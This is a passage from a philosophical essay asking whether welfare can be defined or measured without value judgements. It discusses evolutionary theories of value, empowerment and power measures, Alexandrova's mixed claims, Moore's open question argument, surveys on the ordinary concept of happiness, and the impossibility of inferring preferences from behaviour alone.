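Some authors use evolution to explain value in general. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from the fact that living things constantly have to rebuild themselves. Whatever helps this process is positive for the organism, and whatever hinders it is negative. An organism can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so organisms have evolved substitutes for natural selection. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. In humans, the substitutes also include feelings, learned associations and social norms. Heylighen argues from this theory that language models have no values of their own, because they do not maintain themselves.

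Heylighen's account explains why organisms prefer some things to others, but it does not show that survival or the things they prefer are good. He defines values as "systematic preferences", and someone who thinks a species would be better off extinct can accept his whole account of how its preferences evolved.

Heylighen's theory also makes it harder to derive a value functional from evolution. He argues that an organism's evolved responses never combine into a single utility function, because they deal with different problems on different time scales. Pain makes an animal pull back at once, while fear of a thorn bush makes it choose another path. If he is right, evolution has produced many partial standards but no rule for weighing them, so whoever builds the value functional has to supply the weights.

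In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, Richards makes the stronger claim that fitness is the basic concept of value for all creatures. He argues that something is good only in some respect, for some organism, in some environment. Feathers are good for a penguin as insulation in a cold climate, but would not be good for a tapeworm in a gut. Such statements are true or false regardless of anyone's opinion.

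Richards grounds value in what could affect survival and reproduction. He thinks even pleasure matters because it might reinforce behaviour that affects them. This fits badly with the case of someone dying in agony with no living relatives, whose pain can now make almost no difference to survival or reproduction. Richards can still count the pain as bad, because he includes anything that could have such effects in some possible situation. But then it is bad because of what pain might do in other circumstances, not because of what the dying person is going through.

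### Empowerment

Most people would say that it is better to own a corkscrew than not to, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce the idea that it is good to have options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that sugar around a bacterium, social status in a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account have this in common. All of them increase what the owner can do. Their measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that a being could send from its actions to its own later observations:

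E = max I(A; S).

Here A is the being's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what it observes afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits of information S provides about A. It depends on how likely the being is to take each action, and empowerment is the largest value it can have as those probabilities vary. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Empowerment therefore depends on what the being could do, not on what it does.

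If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the being can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or stay still. In the open, its next action can lead to five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. In a corner, it can reach only three squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. With walls on all four sides, every action leaves it in the same place, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Uncertainty about results reduces empowerment. Two buttons that always produce different results give 1 bit, but if each produces the other's result 10 per cent of the time, they give about 0.53 bits.

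Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment "universal" because they define it the same way for every agent, without reference to a task. They suggest that it might guide organisms towards states that favour survival. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. Both papers present empowerment as a guide to behaviour, but someone might also use it to measure how well a being is placed.

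The score still depends on how many steps ahead we look and how finely we distinguish the results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which empowerment keeps changing as the number of steps alternates between odd and even, so it never converges. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment can depend on the resolution of the measurement when actions and observations are continuous. A dimmer switch gives a prisoner 3 bits if we distinguish eight levels of light and 10 bits if we distinguish 1,024. Testing which levels the prisoner can tell apart would partly settle which resolution to use, but it would not show that all those levels matter to him.

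Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a case in which empowerment goes badly wrong. A person has four possible goals and depends on a robot with two settings. In one setting, the person can flip any of seven switches but cannot reach any of the goals. In the other, the switches do not work, but the person can reach any goal they choose.

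In the first setting, the person has eight choices at each of three steps (one of the seven switches, or nothing), so there are 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories and empowerment is 9 bits. The second setting allows only 13 histories, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none. Its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. By this measure, the person is much better placed in the first setting, where all seven switches are useless, than in the second, which offers everything they might want.

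A defender could say that a lack of options is bad because it is unpleasant. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites evidence that people associate low empowerment with frustration. But this defence makes the standard depend on feelings. The defender could also count only the results the person cares about, which makes the standard depend on preferences.

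### Power over a range of goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that mentions goals explicitly, which Heitzig developed with a colleague named Potham. It takes a list of possible goals and asks how likely the person would be to attain each one if they pursued it. If C(g) is this probability for goal g, the person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal on the list. A larger exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably, and a smaller one favours having many moderate chances. The person who can reach all four goals scores log₂ 4 = 2. The person with the switches can reach none, so the sum is 0 and the score is minus infinity.

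This is the right result, but it depends on the list. Suppose we add seven more goals, each of which is to have a particular switch on, and all the switches are initially off. The person with the switches can now attain seven goals and scores log₂ 7, about 2.81, while the other person still scores 2. We could remove the new goals because nobody has them or because they are trivial. The first reason relies on what people want, and the second is a value judgement.

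Turner and colleagues replace the list with a probability distribution over goals. Their aim is to show that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's power in s is then

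((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the distribution of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

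A different distribution can reverse this order. Turner and colleagues point out that death has the greatest power if the only goal is to be in the state that represents death. Suppose one agent is dead and another can settle in either of two places, A or B. Each possible goal is to be in just one of the three states (dead, A or B), and reaching it is worth 1. If the three goals are equally likely, the living agent has a power of 2/3 and the dead one 1/3. If the goal of being dead has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the living agent has a power of 0.1 and the dead one 0.9.

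Turner and colleagues respond by asking what holds for most distributions. They take a distribution, swap the states' rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting distributions give each state more power. In the example, the probability of 0.9 can belong to death, to A or to B, and the living agent has more power in two of these three cases. They prove that if one state has more options than another, in a precise sense, it has more power in at least as many of these distributions as the other does.

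The vote gives every version of the distribution the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. Treating all versions alike favours no particular goal, so it may be neutral. But it is unclear why someone's welfare should depend on goals they will never have.

Turner and colleagues can correct some odd results by adding facts, without taking a view about which goals are good. For example, some sequence of actions would lead you to choose the winning lottery ticket, so an agent that always acted in the best way would have the power to win. It seems wrong to say that you have this power, because you do not know which ticket to choose. They therefore offer a second version that uses what the agent would actually do in pursuit of each goal, given what it knows.

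Pain is a more serious problem. Suppose one person can choose among three ways of life, all agonising, and another can choose between two, both comfortable. If the rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the person in agony has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers, and the comfortable person has 2/3. The measure favours the life of agony because it treats people as equally likely to want agony or comfort. We could make goals that involve agony less likely because people rarely want it, but then we would be relying on their preferences and would have to decide what to do about people who have adapted to pain. Or we could give those goals less weight because agony is bad, but that is an evaluative assumption.

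## The view that welfare claims always presuppose a value judgement

Every theory so far offers something to measure, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences, survival or open options, but someone still had to judge that this was what makes a life go well. A better theory might avoid that judgement. But every claim about welfare may involve one, in which case no value functional could be both neutral and a measure of welfare.

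### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova argues that ordinary scientific findings about welfare rest on value judgements. She calls such findings mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable. A prudential judgement is about what is good for a particular being.

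One of Alexandrova's examples is the claim that long commutes are bad for well-being. To test it, a psychologist has to decide what counts as well-being as well as measure how long people travel. Alexandrova finds three conceptions of well-being in psychology: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. Suppose that commuters are irritable for two hours a day, but are as satisfied with their lives as anyone else because their jobs pay for houses they love. Commuting then lowers their well-being if well-being is a balance of emotions, but not if it is satisfaction with life.

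The psychologist may not notice that she has made a value judgement. If she uses her field's standard questionnaire, she relies on the founders' view that it captures well-being.

Values also influence which topics scientists study, how they treat their subjects and how much evidence they want before they call a drug dangerous. Alexandrova argues that none of this makes a claim mixed. A chemist may study a poison because she wants to save lives, but the definition of a boiling point doesn't depend on that wish. In a mixed claim, the value judgement limits what the scientist can find. If a psychologist measures well-being by life satisfaction, she can never find that a constant complainer is doing well. Measuring it by feelings rules out the same finding about a tormented artist.

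### Nagel's conditional strategy

The strongest case against this view comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel distinguished appraising from estimating, which people often confuse. We appraise something when we endorse a standard and judge whether the thing meets it. We estimate when we judge how far the thing has the features that a standard mentions, whether or not we endorse that standard. "Estimate" is Alexandrova's usual word, while Nagel's own term was "characterising", as Holroyd notes in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*. In Nagel's example, a physiologist can establish that an animal's blood meets the criteria for anaemia without taking a view on whether anaemia is undesirable.

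Scientists could use this distinction to turn every claim about welfare into a conditional. The psychologist who says that commuting does not harm well-being would report instead that if well-being is satisfaction with life, commuting does not harm it. A hedonist could accept this finding without accepting that well-being is satisfaction with life.

A value functional can also take this conditional form. In the history Sedated, where a drug keeps everyone in bliss, total welfare rises if welfare is pleasure and falls if welfare is the use of one's capacities. Both conditionals are true, and a reader can check them without endorsing either theory of welfare.

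Alexandrova replies that this only moves the value judgement, since somebody still has to choose what to put after the "if". She considers and rejects three ways in which a follower of Nagel might choose.

If scientists adopt the standard of the community they study, they face disagreement among its members about well-being, and Alexandrova argues that any way of resolving this disagreement is itself normative. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers that scientists could use the majority's view or report how many people hold each view. Peters is right that scientists could do either without relying on their own values, because counting opinions is factual. But anyone who then treats the majority's view as the correct account of welfare makes a value judgement, since the majority could be wrong.

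Scientists could also study every standard, but Alexandrova objects that there are too many. In addition to psychology's three conceptions, there are philosophical and religious ones that identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state, and choosing among them all requires judging how plausible they are. Peters points out that a scientist might choose a standard because nobody has studied it yet. That is a good reason to choose a research project, but it would be a strange basis for a government's official measure of welfare.

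The remaining possibility is that philosophers or democratic bodies choose the standard and scientists do the measuring. Alexandrova objects that value questions come up throughout a study. Economists who measure welfare by preferences have to separate "clean" preferences from those that carry no authority. Researchers on child well-being have to say which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. A researcher who sees divorce only as a loss may stop after recording the shock and loneliness of the first months, while one who thinks it can also transform a person will want to follow the couple for years.

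Alexandrova objects to the division of labour mainly because scientists learn about values by learning facts. (Inconvenience matters less, since a philosopher could join the laboratory.) Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. She thinks excluding this knowledge would be a waste. Peters replies that philosophers and officials who did their job properly would ask the psychologists.

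### What a conditional functional can and cannot do

Disagreement within communities does not count against a functional that is only conditional, because "If welfare is pleasure, Sedated is better than the status quo" is true whatever any community thinks about pleasure. The large number of possible standards is not an objection to any single conditional either, but it means that any list of conditionals is probably incomplete and that an author who offers only one needs a reason for choosing it. If the reason is that the standard seems the most plausible account of welfare, the functional is not neutral.

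The choices that recur during a study are a more serious problem, because they can introduce values after the conditional assumption has been stated. Suppose a scientist reports what follows if welfare is authentic happiness. To calculate anything, she has to decide whose happiness is authentic, and the conditional doesn't specify this. She can add her decision to the conditional, but her definition of authenticity may contain further disputed terms. Holroyd discusses Ludwig's version of this objection. A sociologist who asks whether religious people have more friends must define religion and friendship, then define the terms in those definitions, and so on. Holroyd answers that removing some of the hidden judgements is worthwhile even if a few remain.

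Mathematical definitions do better here than questionnaires. Oesterheld's preference theory, for example, leaves open the prior over utility functions and the correct theory of rational choice. An author could specify both in the "if" clause, along with the programming language that determines the prior. The conditional would be very long, but a reader who shared none of the author's values could in principle work out what follows from it.

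A conditional functional can therefore be neutral, but it never implies that a particular history is a catastrophe. An official deciding whether to stop someone from putting the drug in the water may know that the drug will raise welfare if welfare is pleasure and lower it if welfare is the use of one's capacities. To decide on grounds of welfare, she must accept one of these theories or give each some weight, and either requires a value judgement.

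Holroyd reaches a similar conclusion about science. Conditional findings are useful because they prevent confusion. Suppose an economist finds that people who call themselves middle class save more. A colleague who defines class by occupation should not rely on that result, and an explicit "if" makes this clear. But Holroyd thinks values still determine which conditionals scientists study. Peters's example of a standard chosen because nobody has studied it suggests that this is often, but not always, true.

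### Two dangers and three rules

Alexandrova wants scientists to keep mixed claims but to guard against two dangers. The first, imposition, occurs when scientists build into their claims a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For instance, Kahneman and his colleagues proposed measuring a nation's well-being by the average balance of its citizens' positive and negative emotions. Citizens could reasonably object if they think national well-being also includes kindness, mutual trust or a sustainable way of life. The second, inattention, occurs when scientists fail to notice their value judgements. Alexandrova reports that an economist at the British Treasury told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

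She proposes three rules:

1. Make the value judgements explicit. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as a statement that the study takes well-being to be a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions.
2. Check whether the finding holds under the different conceptions of well-being that people accept. If it does, their disagreement does not matter for this purpose.
3. If it does not hold, consult the people concerned.

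The second rule will not always settle the matter. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. So whether economic growth promotes well-being may depend on which of the two we measure.

Alexandrova's example of consultation is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The final measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with objective indicators such as life expectancy and education. She would go further and have scientists, well-being scholars, policymakers and a representative sample of the people affected deliberate together. In her view, a measure that survives this scrutiny has procedural objectivity. It still contains values, but people can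 trust it because the process was open and no group controlled it.

Peters argues that Nagel's conditionals already deal with both dangers. A scientist who writes "if well-being is satisfaction with life" has noticed the assumption, and one who never says which standard is correct cannot impose a standard on anyone. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker, because a government that funds only studies of emotion will base its policies on emotion, however carefully the scientists word their findings. Peters accepts that such an arrangement could be morally wrong, but denies that it would make the findings less objective.

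Other critics question the rules themselves. Besser, reviewing Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, observes that the rules leave philosophy a rather small role, and that some readers will think Alexandrova turns to politics too quickly. Gost (2023), in *Representation-Affecting Claims*, objects that the term "value judgement" is ambiguous, so people may not agree on which claims are mixed. He also thinks Alexandrova says too little about why the dangers matter morally, and why scientists should consult the public instead of its elected representatives. Gost would instead ask whether a definition makes policymakers more likely to overlook people's legitimate interests.

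Consultation is also harder for a value functional than for a national statistic. The British public could answer a questionnaire about British well-being, but a value functional may cover animals, or people who will live in a thousand years. They cannot take part, so others would have to decide how to represent them.

### The open question argument

Alexandrova's case rests mainly on how scientists work. A stronger view is that evaluation is part of the meaning of "welfare", as Hansson thinks it is for "risk". If so, anyone who says that a life went well for someone has evaluated that life, however they measured it.

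G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was writing about goodness in general, but the argument is easy to adapt to welfare. Suppose someone proposes that "good for her" means "pleasant for her". Then the question "This is pleasant for her, but is it good for her?" should be as pointless as "This is pleasant for her, but is it pleasant for her?" Yet the first question makes sense, and people who understand both phrases can disagree about the answer. Moore called this an open question. He thought the same would be true of any other natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

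The main weakness of the argument is that the openness of a question does not show that two phrases refer to different things, even if it shows that they differ in meaning. Before modern chemistry, people could know what "water" meant and still wonder what water was made of, although it was H₂O all along. A hedonist can similarly say that welfare is pleasure as a discovery about welfare rather than a definition of the word.

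However, the hedonist then has to explain how we could discover this. Chemists could investigate water because people agreed on samples of it, such as the liquid in rivers and rain. People agree on fewer samples of welfare, and even when they agree that a life went well, they often disagree about which of its features made it so.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this difficulty in the 1990s with a thought experiment about another planet, which can be adapted to welfare. Suppose we use "welfare" for pleasure, and the planet's inhabitants use the same word for the exercise of capacities. Both groups use it to decide what to want for the people they love. If the inhabitants told us that the drug in Sedated had ruined everyone's welfare, we would probably think that they disagreed with us. But if they used "water" for a different liquid, we would think they were talking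 about something else. This suggests that the meaning of "welfare" depends less on a particular natural property than on how we use the word to guide our concern for people. A hedonist can still insist that one group is wrong about welfare, but comparing how the two groups use the word will not show which one.

### Definitions that reform a concept

Railton, who holds that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them, has a different reply to Moore. He offers his account as a reforming definition, which changes a concept where the old one was vague or confused, and he does not claim that it captures exactly what people already mean. We should judge such a definition by how well it serves the purposes for which we needed the concept. Zoologists reformed the concept of a fish in this way when they stopped counting whales as fish. A competent speaker could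 once have said "It's a whale, so of course it's a fish", but this was no objection to the change.

Moore's argument has little force against a reforming definition, because nobody claims that the old and new concepts are the same. But reformers have to decide which uses of the old concept to preserve. Zoologists wanted to group animals by anatomy and descent, so they could stop classifying whales as fish even though whales live in the sea. A whaler interested only in what he could catch at sea might have kept the old concept of fish.

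We use the concept of welfare partly to decide what to want for someone for that person's own sake. Defining welfare as a high probability of survival would therefore be a bad reform, because a tortured prisoner whom doctors keep healthy would count as doing well, and we judge that torture is bad for him. So even if a reforming definition contains only factual terms, the reasons for adopting it are partly evaluative. Someone who only wanted to predict behaviour could choose a definition on factual grounds alone, but it is unclear why we should call the result welfare.

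### Whether description and evaluation come apart

Some words both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick" and contrasted them with "thin" concepts such as good and right. Calling an act cruel describes what happened and usually also condemns it. Alexandrova counts well-being as thick because it is good to have and because someone who has it is, for example, reasonably healthy and not depressed or lonely.

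If a thick concept is a description with an evaluation attached, we can separate the two. "Cruel" might mean "causes suffering out of indifference or for enjoyment, and is bad for that reason". Anyone who wanted a neutral concept could keep the description and drop the evaluation. If the same were possible for welfare, we could define it neutrally.

Williams doubted that thick concepts work like this. To judge whether it is cruel for a coach to drive an athlete to exhaustion, or for a doctor to tell a patient bluntly that he is dying, we seem to need a sense of what is objectionable about cruelty, and no list of physical and psychological facts would lead us to the same answers in every new case. Williams thought that an anthropologist learning a community's thick concepts would have to understand the point of its evaluations, though not necessarily share them. Hilary Putnam drew a broader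 conclusion in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). If a historian writes that a ruler's exceptional cruelty provoked several revolts, the word "cruelty" both helps to explain the revolts and criticises the ruler, and Putnam saw no way to divide it into a factual part and an evaluative one.

Pekka Väyrynen argued for nearly the opposite view in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). He thinks the evaluation is generally not part of a thick word's meaning, and that listeners infer it from how people normally use the word. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexually explicit shows will hesitate to call one lewd. But they will also hesitate to say "It isn't lewd", because that sounds as if they accept that lewdness would be a fault. If "lewd" meant "sexually explicit and therefore bad", they could deny that the show was lewd without awkwardness.

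Even if Väyrynen is right about cruelty and lewdness, it is difficult to treat welfare in the same way. "Cruel" without the condemnation still leaves us with the idea of causing suffering, but if we remove the idea of being good for someone from "welfare", we can't tell whether we were talking about pleasure, satisfied desires, health or something else, which is the question theories of welfare disagree about.

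If Williams is right instead, people can still apply a concept of welfare they do not share. Once they understand its point, they can report that an event is a catastrophe by a certain community's standards. This claim is also conditional and leaves open whether those standards are correct.

Alexandrova tries to avoid these disputes. She thinks people who doubt that poverty is a real entity with causal powers can treat "poverty causes heart disease" as a convenient way of speaking, and that her rules apply either way.

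### Experiments on the word "happy"

Philosophers have usually relied on their own sense of what words mean, but researchers can also test how other people use them. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe described Maria, who enjoys her days and would not want to do anything else. Some participants read that she was caring, with a good family life and meaningful projects. Others read that she was shallow and wanted only parties and social status. The first group agreed more strongly that Maria was happy. When the researchers described her as feeling terrible all the time, the kind of life she led made no significant difference to whether participants called her unhappy.

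The effect on "happy" was very large (d = 1.60, where d is the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation). Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large. The 2011 article does not give the number of participants.

*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) reports five more studies. In the first, almost 600 people read about characters such as Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital who nearly always feels good and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives sick children vitamins, and in the other she poisons them. The analysis included only participants who accepted that the characters felt good, rarely felt bad and were satisfied. Among the 269 who read a single version, average agreement that the character was happy, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.34 for the good characters and 5.44 for the bad ones (d = 0.66). Among the 184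 who read both versions, the averages were 6.48 and 5.63 (d = 0.55). Experts on happiness answered much like everyone else.

One explanation is that people are reluctant to credit a bad person with something as desirable as happiness. To test this, the researchers showed 125 people a short lecture on either the benefits or the drawbacks of happiness. The lecture on drawbacks made people value happiness less, but it did not reduce the effect of morality on their happiness ratings. In another study, 201 people read about either a mildly immoral person or a violent white supremacist. They rated the white supremacist as slightly happier (5.74 against 5.23), which is also hard to explain by such reluctance.

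People may also assume that immoral characters secretly feel worse. In a study of 203 people, a character's morality affected agreement that the character "is happy" (d = 0.53), but hardly affected agreement that they "feel good" (d = 0.04). The last study, with 400 people, compared moral differences, such as caring for or harming sick children, with non-moral ones, such as being rich or poor. Some participants also read that the characters had positive feelings and were satisfied with their lives.

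| Difference between the lives | Told that the characters feel good | Rating for good life | Rating for bad life | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | No | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.38 |
| Moral | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 | 0.94 |
| Non-moral | No | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| Non-moral | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.32 |

Once participants knew that a character felt good, the character's wealth no longer made a statistically significant difference to participants' ratings, but the character's morality still did. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral value is one of the criteria for the ordinary concept of happiness.

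In the draft *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) re-examined the participants who had read both versions in the first of these studies. 67 per cent had given the good and the bad character the same rating, so a minority had produced the whole difference in the averages. Even the bad characters received ratings well above the midpoint of the scale. Participants who rated them lower often explained that such a person must be mentally ill, addicted or deceiving himself. Only half gave equal ratings for a man who abuses his niece, compared with about 80 per cent for the nurse.

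Kneer and Haybron therefore chose forms of immorality that the person's society approves of, so that the person could live with them comfortably. They asked 164 people to compare either a cheerful slave owner with an equally cheerful doctor in the American South of the early 1800s, or a tribal warrior who tortures outsiders with a trader who treats them well. About four in five rated the two characters as equally happy, and the overall effect was fairly small (d = 0.35). When asked directly, about four in five also said they used "happy" only for a positive state of mind.

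In a related study of 283 people, Kneer and Haybron (2023) added a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country, and asked about more than happiness. They report in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* that a character's morality had a modest effect on whether people called him happy (d = 0.36) or said he was doing well (d = 0.43), but a much larger effect on whether they said he "leads a good life" (d = 1.02). Most people seem to think the slave owner is doing well but does not have a good life.

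These results make it doubtful that most people treat morality as part of happiness or well-being. Some people may, since roughly a quarter of participants rated the immoral characters as less happy or as doing less well. The samples were English-speaking, and Kneer and Haybron acknowledge that the findings may not hold elsewhere.

### What usage can show about welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of happiness distinguishes the question of what the word means from the question of what happiness is. Surveys address the first question. They can show that a definition departs from ordinary use, so its author needs to warn readers or choose another word. Phillips and colleagues do not think psychologists should add morality to their definition of happiness, just as economists need not change their technical definition of preference because other people use the word differently.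 But they suggest that the difference between the psychological definition and ordinary use may explain why the public finds some results surprising, such as the finding that selfish people can be happier.

Surveys can also weaken arguments that appeal to what everybody supposedly thinks. Some philosophers since Plato have held that a seriously immoral person cannot flourish, citing our reluctance to say that such a person has a good life. If most people use "good life" more broadly than "well-being", this reluctance is poor evidence about well-being. Kneer and Haybron add that the philosophers could still be right, because ordinary people may be mistaken.

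Kneer and Haybron (2024) found in *Happiness and well-being* that people's use of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on a person's psychological state than on external conditions. This result does not measure what is good for anyone, though a hedonist might welcome it. Even if everyone surveyed called a deceived but contented husband well off, we could still sensibly ask whether the deception was bad for him.

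The experiments also tested only whether moral judgements affect how people use these words, and a concept can be free of moral judgement and still be evaluative. Someone who says that the slave owner is doing well may be ignoring his victims, but is still making a prudential judgement that his comfort, friendships and hobbies are good for him. To find out whether people's concept of welfare is purely descriptive, researchers would need to study participants who agree on all the facts about a life, including its pleasures, desires and achievements. If the participants still disagreed about how well the life went, researchers could count their answers to learn which view was more popular, but not which was correct.

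## Whether the facts about a being settle what it wants

Even if everyone made the value judgement that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, we would still have to find out what each being wants. A theorem about inferring preferences shows that behaviour alone cannot settle this seemingly factual question, even if we know what the being would do in every situation.

### Wants and planners

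Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p is whatever turns those wants into acts, including all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

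p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows it perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

Suppose Nadia always picks tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

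| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| She dislikes tea and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict every choice she makes between the two drinks. But if a blight destroys the world's tea and she has to drink coffee, her welfare falls by 1 under the first, rises by 1 under the second and stays the same under the third.

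Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding the same number to all of Nadia's rewards does not change which drink she prefers. Watching her in only a few situations may leave several reward functions possible. Watching her in more situations can rule some of them out, but it does not help separate the three explanations in the table.

The ambiguity can lead a helper to choose badly. Suppose the helper must bring Nadia a drink, and her rewards for tea and coffee could be anything from −1 to 1. Whichever drink the helper brings, she might lose 2 by not getting the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

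### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Relativity is simpler, but choosing it over the angel theory doesn't change anyone's predictions. The choice between theories matters much more when they are about preferences. A comment on the post compares two such theories. In one, people would rather not drink coffee and do so because of some limitation or mistake. In the other, people want heroin and avoid it by mistake. Both theories can fit everything people do, but someone who acted on the second would give people heroin.

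Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. If a planner and reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because they take only a few instructions to build from it. One combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that follows the policy regardless of reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. A third changes the 1 to -1 and has a planner that picks the lowest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate, and they are among the simplest that fit.

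Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs cancel, so the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour. The program needed to describe the reversed pair is only slightly longer, although the pair implies that people most want to avoid whatever they seem to pursue.

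Solomonoff's simplicity prior roughly halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program, so a program only ten bits longer makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less likely. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, as it did for the heater's goal. If the language has a built-in command for finding the smallest number in a list but none for finding the largest, the program that describes Nadia as disliking tea may be the shorter one.

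Other measures of simplicity do not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the habit pair is still among the simplest when we also count how long a program takes to run. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they argue

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy needs no assumption about simplicity or language. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic steps such as reversing a reward function take only a few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an extremely long program. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between any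 two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, inventing such a language would not help us discover what people want, because we would have to know the sensible pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They do not prove this, and they doubt that anyone can easily define "sensible" precisely. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify the strength of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's reports of their own values can change with the order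 of the questions. Choosing one set of judgements therefore requires information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, they cite the long failure to find a simple way to infer people's wants from their behaviour, which they call indicative but not a proof.

In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one referee criticised an earlier draft for relying on a strong assumption about complexity without justifying it. After reading the reply, the referee found the explanation convincing. The referee considered the result about simplicity the paper's main new contribution, since Everitt and colleagues had largely established the rest.

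Even if the conjecture were false, the sensible pair would be only about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still would not clearly select it. The argument about reversed pairs does not use the conjecture.

### Assuming that beings are roughly rational

Oesterheld's preference theory avoids the reversal because it assumes the imagined agent who chose a structure was approximately rational, rather than allowing every planner. Suppose Nadia could have been built either to always pick tea or to always pick coffee. An agent who wanted her to have tea would build the tea-picker with probability 0.95, one who wanted her to avoid tea would do so with probability 0.05, and one who didn't care would do so with probability 0.5. If the three goals have equal priors and Nadia is the tea-picker, their posteriors are about 0.63, 0.03 and 0.33. The reversed goal is very unlikely because we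 assumed that planners usually serve their goals.

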